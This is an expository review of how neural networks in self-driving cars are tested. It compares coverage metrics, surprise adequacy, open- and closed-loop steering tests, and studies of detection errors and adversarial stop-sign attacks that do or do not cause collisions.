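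Tian and colleagues give a different argument for coverage, that it varies with the steering angle and so reflects the variety of a network's behaviour. Coverage correlated strongly with angle for Epoch (0.78), but the correlations for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11) were very weak, though statistically significant in a large sample.

### Measuring surprise

Neuron coverage does not distinguish an activation just above the threshold from one ten times as large. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, wanted a measure that does, and that rates each image individually. They started from the idea that a network is more likely to fail on inputs that differ from its training data.

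They record the outputs of all the neurons in one layer for every training image. Each image gives one list of numbers, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Placing a small bell curve on each point and averaging the curves gives a density f, which is high where training images are common. The surprise of a new image x is

surprise(x) = −log f(x)

where f(x) is the density at the image's own point. A second version compares an image's distance to its own class with the distance to the nearest other class. It doesn't suit steering, because steering angles have no classes.

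Kim, Feldt and Yoo rate a whole test set by dividing the range of surprise, up to a chosen limit, into 1,000 equal intervals and counting how many contain at least one image. They think a good test set should include both familiar and strange images. The limit is necessary because an image unrelated to driving can be arbitrarily surprising.

The test set started as the 5,614 Udacity test images for DAVE-2 and grew by 700 DeepXplore images at a time. The table also shows two finer versions of neuron coverage. One divides each neuron's range during training into 1,000 sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. The other counts neurons that exceed their highest training value.

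| Measure | Original images | Plus one black rectangle | Plus several rectangles | Plus lighting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 79.6% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% |
| Sections of the training range | 33.5% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 37.9% |
| Neurons above their training range | 1.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Surprise coverage | 30% | 42% | 42% | 76% |

Surprise coverage responds much more to the new images than neuron coverage does, especially to the lighting changes. Adding altered images raised surprise coverage on Chauffeur from 48.9% to 58.4%, while neuron coverage stayed between 22% and 23%. Chauffeur images with higher surprise tended to be harder for a person to make out.

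That doesn't establish that the surprising images cause worse steering. Kim, Feldt and Yoo did find that networks that classify digits and small photographs became less accurate as more surprising images entered the test. In 23 retraining experiments, three of them on DAVE-2, they added images from narrower or wider ranges of surprise, and the full range gave the best result in 13.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

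Critics soon pointed out that neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons, and adds that faulty behaviour can remain even at full coverage. The difference from Pei and colleagues' 2.5% to 3.9% is partly due to the choice of network and threshold.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises another objection, arguing that the early searches found faults because they were built to fool the network, and that their high coverage was incidental. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, turned up throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide into cells, while natural images were very sparse in it.

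The most extensive test is by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard attacks, which alter pixels to cause wrong outputs, and added a term that rewards evenly spread activations and so tends to raise coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, including DAVE-2 and one of its variants. They then calculated how coverage, at four thresholds, correlated with three qualities of a test set:

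- the share of images that caused a wrong output, which for steering meant an angle in the wrong two-degree interval
- how natural the images looked, according to two standard statistical scores
- how evenly the outputs were spread over the possible answers

Of 64 correlations with wrong outputs, 33 were negative and two were strong and positive, both for the same digit network. The correlations for DAVE-2 ranged from −0.45 to 0.30.

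The results for naturalness were worse, with only one of 64 correlations supporting the idea that higher coverage goes with more natural images. On DAVE-2, under one attack and with a threshold of 0.2, coverage had a correlation of 0.97 with a score that rises as images become less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest, and found that many of the resulting road scenes were completely white but kept their original steering angles. A completely white image gives no information about where to steer, so an error on it reveals little about the network.

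The outputs also became skewed. In an experiment on handwritten digits, raising coverage by about 40% made the network classify 45% of the images as an eight, although all digits were equally common in the set. Images of eights already activate many neurons, so pushing an image towards an eight is an easy way to raise coverage.

These experiments are evidence against using coverage as a goal for generating tests, but weaker evidence about using it to choose among existing road images, which Harel-Canada and colleagues did not test. As they increased the weight of the coverage term from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' success rate fell from 65% to 35%, but almost any competing goal would make an attack less effective. One of the attacks could also change each pixel by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, several times the 0.028 that was enough to take the taxiing aircraft off its taxiway. Harel-Canada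 and colleagues do not call coverage useless, and they recommend combining it with other goals, such as naturalness.

Neuron coverage is also loosely defined. At a threshold of 0.5, the original images used by Harel-Canada and colleagues covered 2.5% of the neurons in DAVE-2, while those used by Kim, Feldt and Yoo covered 79.6%. Part of the gap comes from the number of images, since Harel-Canada and colleagues used 100 and Kim, Feldt and Yoo used 5,614. But the two groups also count different numbers of neurons in DAVE-2, 82,669 and 1,560 respectively. This is probably because a convolutional network applies each filter at many positions in the image, and one can count the filter once or at every position.

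### Refined criteria and the state of the dispute

Defenders of coverage have mostly responded by proposing better criteria. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many proposed since 2017. According to the survey, their common rationale is that internal states that ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unusual inputs. Some criteria are based on groups of neurons or the order of activations over time.

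NLC, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no thresholds. For each layer, it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, then adds up the results. It outperformed the older criteria in their experiments. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, who include two of the inventors of surprise adequacy, question whether NLC measures coverage at all.

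In their main example, two tests give one neuron activations of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test set has lower coverage. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The result is 62.5 if the tests at +5 and −5 come first, because NLC keeps all four, and 100 if they come last, because it ignores them. On large photographs, shuffling the same test images changed the total by up to 10.42%. More than 89% of the total also came from the last layer alone.

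Their other criticism applies to most research on coverage. Researchers have usually judged a criterion by whether coverage rises when they add adversarial examples, but a test set made up entirely of odd cases can reveal many faults and still cover little of a network's normal behaviour. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend testing criteria against the kinds of faults developers introduce, such as a badly chosen training setting. In a small trial with 101 deliberately damaged networks, an ordinary test set exposed 44 and a set of slightly altered images exposed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such an altered set must be weaker.

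They also report that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults, which makes it hard to rank the criteria. Their experiments use image classifiers, not steering networks. Other recent work is even further from driving, such as *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). A more promising alternative measures coverage of input features instead of neurons. It uses a second network to describe each input by a few features and checks which combinations of features the tests include. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with the number of faults found.

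So the case against plain neuron coverage as a target is fairly strong, and high coverage is little reason to trust a steering network. It is still unclear whether a refined criterion helps to choose better road images.

### One frame at a time

The test images can be useful whether or not the coverage figure is meaningful. DeepXplore and DeepTest give engineers images on which a network contradicts other networks or its own earlier answer, and surprise adequacy identifies images unlike the training data. But these are all open-loop tests of a single module, which Tang and colleagues distinguish from tests of the whole system.

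DeepTest reports 4,112 errors by the Rambo steering network in fog. This count doesn't distinguish errors that pull the car steadily to one side from errors that alternate direction from frame to frame, although a steady pull is far more likely to take the car off the road.

Suppose networks A and B from the lane example both compute the true offset x from the image and pass it to two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives x. Network A then adds 0.4, and network B multiplies by −0.2. Two test images, one from each side of the centre, activate both neurons and so give full coverage of the hidden neurons in either network. If the training images are the same, every new image also gets the same surprise score in both networks. DeepXplore would quickly find that A and B disagree at almost every offset, but it would not show that B is the one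 that drives the car out of its lane.

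## Steering networks tested on recorded images and in a simulator

Ul Haq and colleagues examined how well steering errors on fixed images predict whether a car will stray from its lane. They tested three steering networks on the same 90 driving scenarios, first in open loop and then in closed loop. One of the networks, Chauffeur, also appears in the DeepTest experiments.

### The same scenario in open and closed loop

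The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, date from the 2016 Udacity competition and control only the steering. Autumn first computes how the image moves from frame to frame, while Chauffeur combines each image with the previous 100. Both use cropped images, whereas Komanda uses the whole frame. On the competition's 5,614 test images, the average error was about 0.9 degrees for Autumn, 1.4 for Chauffeur and 1.0 for Komanda.

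The new scenarios came from PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues described each scene by 32 attributes, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the car's speed. They chose 90 scenarios that together contain every possible pair of attribute values. These scenarios cover far more than the Udacity test images, which show only sunny weather.

For the open-loop test, the simulator itself drove the car along the road, recorded the images and computed the correct steering angle for each. The scores were the average steering error in open loop and the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in closed loop.

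To compare the two scores, Ul Haq and colleagues set a limit for each. They counted a drive as a violation if the car strayed 1.05 m from the lane centre, which is 70% of the 1.5 m that they count as leaving the lane. To find a matching limit for the steering error, they assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a time of 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react. A car covers 22.5 m in that time, and moving 1 m sideways over that distance means travelling about 2.5 degrees off course. They therefore treated an average error of 2.5 degrees or more as unacceptable.

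This conversion is rough. At 60 km/h, the same angle would take the car 2 m sideways in the same time. The calculation also applies to a car that points 2.5 degrees off course, but a car with its wheels turned too far keeps turning. If the angle is that of the front wheels, a constant error of 2.5 degrees would move an ordinary car about 4 m sideways in 2.7 seconds, so the limit would be too lenient. The unit is also uncertain, because Ul Haq and colleagues took the 25-degree scale from Tian and colleagues and found no other information about it.

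### What a large error predicts

| Network | Greatest distance from lane centre | Average error below 2.5° | Average error 2.5° or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Below 1.05 m | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Autumn | 1.05 m or more | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Chauffeur | Below 1.05 m | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Chauffeur | 1.05 m or more | 57 | 15 | 72 |
| Komanda | Below 1.05 m | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Komanda | 1.05 m or more | 53 | 23 | 76 |
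| All three | Below 1.05 m | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| All three | 1.05 m or more | 150 | 74 | 224 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In almost every disagreement, the network passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test.

A large average error was a reliable sign that the car would stray, as it did in 74 of 76 such cases. The abstract says that large errors "always" led to severe violations, but there were two exceptions. Both were borderline, with average errors of 2.6 and 2.7 degrees and greatest distances just under the limit. Ul Haq and colleagues found that the cars would have strayed further on a longer road.

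However, the car strayed in 224 of all 270 drives (83%), so about 63 of the 76 cases, rather than 74, would have been violations even if the error had no connection with the outcome. The open-loop test also identified only 74 of the 224 violations (33%). When a network passed the test, the car still strayed 77% of the time, so passing was only weak evidence that the car would not stray.

The rank correlation between the two scores does not depend on the choice of limits. It is 1 if a scenario with a larger error always has a larger distance, and 0 if there is no such tendency. For all three networks it was between 0 and 0.5. Ul Haq and colleagues add that halving the error limit to 1.25 degrees changes the counts but still leaves many disagreements between the two tests, with the open-loop test being more optimistic.

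They attribute the missed violations to small errors that accumulate. In one scenario the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every recorded image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. The way the two scores are calculated probably contributes too. The network's error is averaged, while the car's distance from the lane centre is scored by its maximum, so a longer road gives the car more chances to stray without necessarily raising the average error.

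The proportions also depend on which scenarios are in the test. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, used 50 scenarios and only two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur. All 48 large errors came with violations, but so did 39 of the 52 small ones. The open-loop test therefore caught 48 of 87 violations, or 55%. With the later set of 90 scenarios, it caught only 34% of the same two networks' violations.

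These results concern average error on ordinary images. Ul Haq and colleagues did not use gradients or a verification tool to search for small changes that would mislead the networks, so we can't tell from the missed violations how much such a search would have found. The networks also drove poorly in this simulator, which makes it hard to judge how well open-loop error would detect the rare failures of a network that drives well. Ul Haq and colleagues expect the result to hold for any driving network whose output affects its next input. They think open-loop testing would be enough for a network that only warns a human driver.

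### Looking for simulations to skip

If the two tests reliably agreed under some conditions, an engineer could skip the simulations in those cases. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to learn such conditions from the scenario attributes.

1. For each network, they used the 90 scenarios to find the attributes most closely associated with agreement or disagreement. This left six attributes for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda.
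2. They ran more scenarios with new combinations of these attributes, and a rule-learning program turned the results into if-then rules.
3. They generated further scenarios that met each rule's condition, until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

The whole study took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

| Network | Condition | The two tests should | Accuracy after step 2 | Accuracy after step 3 |
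|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Dashed line at the kerb | Disagree | 58% | 61% |
| Autumn | Curved road | Disagree | 88% | 95% |
| Autumn | Any other | Agree | 65% | 61% |
| Chauffeur | Fog lights on | Agree | 59% | 58% |
| Chauffeur | Straight road with pavement | Agree | 90% | 71% |
| Chauffeur | Curved road | Agree | 70% | 55% |
| Chauffeur | Any other | Disagree | 76% | 76% |
| Komanda | Rain and no buildings | Agree | 76% | 59% |
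| Komanda | Any other | Disagree | 69% | 67% |

No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. All five rules also did worse in step 3, so part of their early success was luck. The best rule is still somewhat informative, since Chauffeur's two tests agreed in only 37% of the original 90 scenarios. But an engineer who relied on it to skip simulations would be wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

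The rules also differ between networks. On curved roads, the two tests nearly always disagreed for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the agreement to Chauffeur's poor steering on curves, which shows up in both tests. Agreement can therefore mean that the network failed both tests.

They conclude that open-loop results can't reduce the amount of simulation needed. They are right that the results don't justify skipping the scenarios a network passes, but the results could help decide which simulations to run first. Running the 76 scenarios with large errors first would have produced 74 violations, about 11 more than running 76 scenarios chosen at random. The rule for Autumn on curved roads is similarly useful because it identifies conditions in which a small average error means very little.

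The saving also depends on where the images come from. In this study the simulator had to produce them, so each scenario needed a simulated drive before the open-loop test could start. The saving is greater when recordings already exist or when several networks share one set of images.

### The last three seconds

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the earlier two-network study with different methods and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected, among other things, to averaging the steering error over a whole drive. If a network steers 10 degrees wrong for three seconds of a one-minute drive and 0.5 degrees wrong for the rest, its average error is just under 1 degree. That is far below the limit, but those three seconds could easily take the car off the road.

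Their other main objection was that the correct angles came from the simulator's autopilot. An autopilot with full information about the road stays near the lane centre, while the network may drift, so the two get different images in the same scenario. The autopilot's steering angle is then a poor guide to how the network should have steered.

Stocco and colleagues trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and for a simulated copy of the car and track. The networks drove the track without trouble until the researchers altered the camera images with effects such as noise, blur and fog. For each network in each setting, they compared 18 drives that ended off the track with 18 that did not.

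They measured the error only in the three seconds before the car left the track. For the correct angle, they used the human driver's steering angle from the most similar-looking training image from the same part of the track. The limit was again 2.5 degrees.

| Setting | Network | Failed drives with a small error | Successful drives with a large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Autumn | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
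| Simulator | Chauffeur | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Physical car | Autumn | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Physical car | Chauffeur | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over the whole drive in the simulator, the open-loop test missed about half the failures and gave no false alarms, much as in the original study.

The false alarms with the physical car were partly due to differences in driving style. In one bend, the human driver steered about 10 degrees to the right and Autumn steered 16 degrees, but the car stayed on the track either way.

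Stocco and colleagues see their results as strong support for open-loop testing. The results do show that the networks usually made large errors before the car left the track. But this method can't be used to decide which simulations to run. Finding the last three seconds requires knowing when the car left the track, and the images from those seconds exist only because the network had already steered the car there. An open-loop test could reveal the same errors only if its recordings included similar images.

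### Better images and better measures

Codevilla and colleagues tested what happens when the images do include such views. They trained 45 steering networks with different designs and training data, saved each at several stages of training, and let them drive to destinations in the simulator CARLA. The networks controlled only the steering. Codevilla and colleagues then calculated how closely each open-loop measure tracked the share of trips a network completed (its success rate) in a town and weather absent from the training data. They left out the half of the networks with the worst open-loop scores.

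| Open-loop measure | Images | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, steering deliberately disturbed | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Error above a set fraction of the correct angle | Front camera | 0.64 |

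Changing the images had the largest effect on the correlation. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their pictures resemble what a car sees when it has turned off course and can expose faults like network B's in the lane example. Weighting errors by the car's speed, or summing them over successive frames, did not improve the correlation, although both seem sensible.

Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether the measures identified the best network. They made 12 comparisons, each between networks that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data. The best driver had the lowest squared error in 6 of them, and the lowest relative measure (the table's last row, with the fraction set at 10%) in 10. Some of these successes depended on tiny differences. In one town, a network trained on 25 hours of driving completed 76% of its trips, against 60% for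 one trained on 5 hours, but the share of frames with an excessive error was 92.6% for the first network and 92.8% for the second.

Aich and colleagues tested the same measures on 82 variants of a newer driving system, on longer routes with traffic. They compared the measures with a driving score that combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The correlation was only 0.22 for the choice of left, straight or right and 0.56 for the relative error, so the 2018 results did not generalize well.

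Aich and colleagues' own measure gives more weight to images on which the network is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by switching off random neurons, running the network several times on the same image and measuring how much its outputs vary. Weighting by this uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.69, or to 0.80 when they used disagreement among several networks instead. The measure combines several kinds of error using weights that they optimised, so it may work less well on other systems. On a small radio-controlled car in a pedestrian area, the unweighted error in steering and speed tracked the driving score better than the weighted version did.

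These correlations show how well a measure ranks networks. Ul Haq and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and compared scenarios, which is closer to deciding what to simulate next. A measure that identifies the best of 45 networks could still be poor at predicting where that network will fail.

### Disturbed images on a real street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) made the comparison on a full-size Volkswagen Passat. They trained a steering network similar to DAVE-2 on drives along a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They then altered its camera images with about 40 kinds of disturbance, such as rain, blur and patterns drawn over the picture, each at five levels of severity.

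In the open-loop test, they applied the disturbances to a recorded drive of 3,840 images and measured how far the network's steering output moved from its output on the undisturbed images. In the closed-loop test, they altered the live camera images while the network steered the car at 20 km/h. They started at the highest severity and tried lower ones only after a failure. They left out a few disturbances that took too long to compute for live driving.

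The rank correlation between squared steering error and failure rate was 0.56, slightly higher than in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues. The error for an individual disturbance could still be misleading. Raindrops produced an average squared error of 0.80, but the car completed the route at the highest severity. A blur that imitates glass produced an error of only 0.23, yet the car steered too sharply and failed at the three highest severities.

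Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five worst combinations of disturbance and severity in each test and found no overlap. This is weak evidence against the open-loop test, because dozens of combinations ended in failure on the road and many must tie for worst. Their detailed results are more favourable to the open-loop test. Of the disturbances that ran live, the five with the largest average error all caused failures at three or more severities, while the eight with the smallest, all below 0.1, caused none.

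A large error was again a good sign of failure, but unlike in the PreScan scenarios, a very small error was also a fairly good sign of safety. This is probably because the network drove the street well without disturbances, so a disturbance that barely changed its output should barely change its driving. Ul Haq and colleagues instead measured error against an ideal driver, and their networks often strayed whatever the conditions. An engineer whose network already drives well could therefore use open-loop tests to rank disturbances from strongest to weakest, though the cases in between would still need driving tests. The evidence so far comes from one network on one street.

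Systems with separate modules can also tolerate errors that look serious in isolation. *MoDitector* (2025) describes an experiment that added random noise to the output of the perception, prediction and planning modules in turn. With moderate noise, at most 17% of runs ended in system failure, and only extreme noise caused failures more often. Ranking simulations by the size of a module's error would therefore waste many runs on such a system. *MoDitector* argues instead for a method that links a module's errors to the scenarios where they make the whole system fail.

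## Obstacle detection errors that do and do not cause collisions

In a car with separate modules, the perception network detects other vehicles and pedestrians, usually as three-dimensional boxes. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, and a planner decides how to drive around them. The car can tolerate some detection errors, because the tracker can bridge a short gap in the detections and many errors concern objects that don't affect the route. But a detector with an excellent score can still make the few errors that cause a crash.

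### A high score and a crash

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for detection errors that barely lower a detector's score but still make the planner cause a collision. Their main measure was the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a public dataset of street scenes. Half of the score is average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and produces few phantom ones, and the other half measures how accurate the boxes it draws around objects are, for example in position and heading. A perfect detector scores 1. In a variant, NDS-t, half the score depends on the longest unbroken stretch in which the detector misses an object, because trackers usually bridge shorter gaps.

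They tested two planners in CARLA. One computes an optimal path, while the other follows its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. The tracker keeps a lost object for one second. They also built a statistical model of the errors of BEVFusion, a strong detector that combines camera images and laser scans. They tuned the system until 100 random samples from this model caused no collision in any scenario, then began the search:

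1. They hid one vehicle from the planner for a whole run, repeated this for each vehicle, and kept the cases that ended in a collision.
2. They shortened the gap in the detections as far as possible while the car still crashed.
3. They restored some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and heading. If the score rose and the car still crashed, they kept the change and tried another.

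The table shows the errors that the search found in each scenario when its aim was to raise NDS.

| Scenario | Planner | Missed detections | Average position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Lane-following | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | Lane-following | 67 of 682 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a parked car | Optimising | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
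| Right turn | Optimising | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn | Optimising | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors of a few centimetres were enough to cause a collision. Most of the errors that the search found scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's own results on nuScenes. That comparison probably makes the errors look less severe than they are, because the scenarios contain only a few vehicles and the search barely altered the detections of those not involved in the collision. The scores are also averages, so they don't show when the errors occurred. The errors were concentrated in the moments when the car was close to the other vehicle, and some of them shifted the other vehicle's detected position step by step in a way that caused tracking errors.

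It is unclear how often such errors would occur on the road. They are fairly likely under the error model, but small random changes to them usually prevented the collision, so each one is an isolated case. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the total probability of all such cases. They also changed the detections directly rather than looking for images that would make BEVFusion produce these errors.

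*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic error model, which also produces phantom objects and errors that affect several objects at once. The model imitated three camera-based detectors on real street scenes, and the errors found with it raised a learned planner's collision rate by up to 85%.

Short gaps in detection also cause crashes in complete driving software. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run in which Apollo, Baidu's driving software, stopped detecting a pedestrian for a few frames. Apollo planned a new path as if the pedestrian were gone, then detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision.

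### Stop signs that the detector misses and the car obeys

A detector can also miss an object in most frames without changing the car's behaviour. Research on physical adversarial examples, which are real objects with a printed pattern that misleads a network, has often measured only how many frames the detector gets wrong. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign.

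They filmed printed signs from 4 to 45 m away and measured how often each of four detectors missed them at each distance. Then they simulated a car approaching the sign and randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. The rest of the system was a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and conventional controllers.

The average miss rate was between 5% and 71%, depending on the attack and the detector, but no attack made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

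The main reason is that the average includes distances at which a miss does no harm. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 15 m to stop from 30 mph. With one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 m, so the tracker had registered it in time. The 71% figure is especially misleading because it comes from an older detector, YOLO v2, which missed even the unaltered sign in every frame beyond 20 m. Averaged in the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66%.

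The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it looks. With thirty runs per attack, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 10%. The simulation also treated each frame as independent. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six misses in a row, which almost never happens if each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss. On a real road, successive frames look alike, so misses probably cluster.

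Whether a detection error causes a violation also depends on the car's braking and tracking. Wang and colleagues repeated one attack at 35 mph with different braking limits and tracker settings. There were no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². When braking was limited to 3.4 m/s², the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with settings from Autoware, another driving system. The gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m, and at 36 m the detector missed the sign in nearly every frame.

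Other attacks were more dangerous. A published attack that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. When Wang and colleagues designed stop-sign attacks that accounted for the whole vehicle, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs. The early stop-sign attacks caused no violations, so miss rates were a poor measure of them, but altered signs can still be dangerous.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested printed patterns against three complete driving systems in CARLA. Patterns meant to stop the car worked on all three. Patterns meant to steer it off course changed the path predicted by the networks in two of the systems, but the cars kept to their routes. In one, a rule based on satellite positioning overruled the network, and the car left its lane only after Wong and colleagues switched the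 rule off. In the other, the attack failed even without such rules, probably because of how the controller converts the path into steering.

### Simulating a perfect and a useless detector

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a method for finding out in advance where a detection error can matter, which could save an engineer a lot of work. "Falsification" means searching for a counterexample to a requirement. The method is "compositional" because it analyses the network and the rest of the system separately, then combines the results. VerifAI, the toolkit that Fremont and colleagues used on TaxiNet, came from the same research group.

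The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary car. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a network that detects whether the picture contains a car. The initial speed can be up to 40 mph and the initial distance up to 60 m. The system must always keep the distance to the car ahead above zero.

1. They simulate the system with a detector that is always right. Any start that still ends in a collision is a failure that no network could prevent.
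2. They repeat the simulations with a detector that is always wrong. A start that is safe even now doesn't depend on the network.
3. They keep the starts that are safe with the perfect detector and end in a collision with the useless one. This set is the "region of uncertainty". A start at 25 mph and 40 m lies inside it.
4. They search the network alone for mistakes on pictures that belong to this region. They varied the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, and tested 1,000 combinations. AlexNet, an early image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, for example in dark pictures.
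5. They run the complete system from 25 mph and 40 m with one of these pictures. The car crashes.

The simulator lets the car pass through the obstacle, so the smallest distance in a run can be negative. In this run it was −24.6 m. The table includes five other starts that the search had flagged as possible failures.

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Smallest distance in the run (m) | Collision |
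|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.6 | Yes |
| 27 | 45 | −23.9 | Yes |
| 31 | 56 | −24.4 | Yes |
| 24 | 35 | 7.4 | No |
| 25 | 45 | 7.7 | No |
| 28 | 50 | 9.9 | No |

Step 5 is necessary because three of the six starts were harmless. The useless detector never recovers, but a real one may recognise the car as it gets closer. For the start at 27 mph and 45 m, Dreossi and colleagues also moved the other car sideways in the picture, to a position where AlexNet recognised it. The collision no longer happened, and the smallest distance was 9.1 m, which confirms that the missed detection caused the crash.

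The method also identifies harmless errors. For example, Inception-v3, a newer network, made an isolated mistake on a picture of a car less than 5 m away. The braking system uses radar at that distance, so the mistake has no effect.

The region of uncertainty depends on the whole vehicle, including its brakes. Stopping from 25 mph within the radar's 30 m requires a deceleration of only about 2.1 m/s², so the crash in the example reflects a weakness in the simulated braking system as well as in the network. If the system braked at 6 m/s² as soon as the radar detected the car, the vehicle could stop from about 42 mph within 30 m. At the speeds tested, no start beyond 30 m would then end in a collision, whatever mistakes the camera network made.

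The results for a perfect detector and an always-wrong one don't always bound the results for detectors in between. In the Apollo run, the software changed its plan because the pedestrian disappeared and then came back. A detector that is right half the time can make a planner begin a manoeuvre and abandon it midway, which neither extreme would do. It is also unclear what "always wrong" should mean for a detector that returns boxes, because a box can be wrong in many ways. The method therefore suits a yes-or-no detector and a simple braking rule better than the planners that Sadeghi and colleagues tested.

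In a second example, a car in a driving simulator braked only when a network recognised a cow on the road. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images. Dreossi and colleagues skipped the two extreme detectors and searched directly for cow pictures that the network misclassified. Most of these pictures led to collisions when used in the simulator.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

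Dreossi and colleagues' method needs a simulator, but developers usually compare detectors on recorded scenes. Average precision is poorly suited to this purpose because it gives a phantom car in a distant parking space the same weight as one directly ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change the vehicle's plan.

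They trained a planning network on nuScenes. From a map and the objects of the last two seconds, it predicts where the car will be at each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, as probabilities over a grid of 30 cm squares. They run it once with the true objects, which gives the probabilities p, and once with the detector's output, which gives q. Their measure, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the difference between the two predictions over all future times. For each time, the difference is

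sum over all squares of p × log(p / q)

A perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

In a simplified example, a planner can either brake or drive on. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead and the planner, given the true objects, would brake with a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability might fall to 0.1. The measured difference is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car, the probability might fall only to 0.88, for a difference of about 0.002. A simple count would treat each error as one missed object.

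To test this on real scenes, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from the list of detected objects. NDS hardly depended on which vehicles they removed, but PKL penalised the loss of close and fast ones more heavily. They also showed people scenes on which PKL and the standard measures disagreed, and the people agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

The planner is also PKL's main weakness. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, notes that the planner's errors can distort the result. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) notes that a planner trained on true objects may behave differently from one tuned to a particular detector, and that a score is hard to interpret without studying how the planner fails. PKL also assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the four seconds, and it measures how much the plan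 changes rather than whether the new plan is dangerous.

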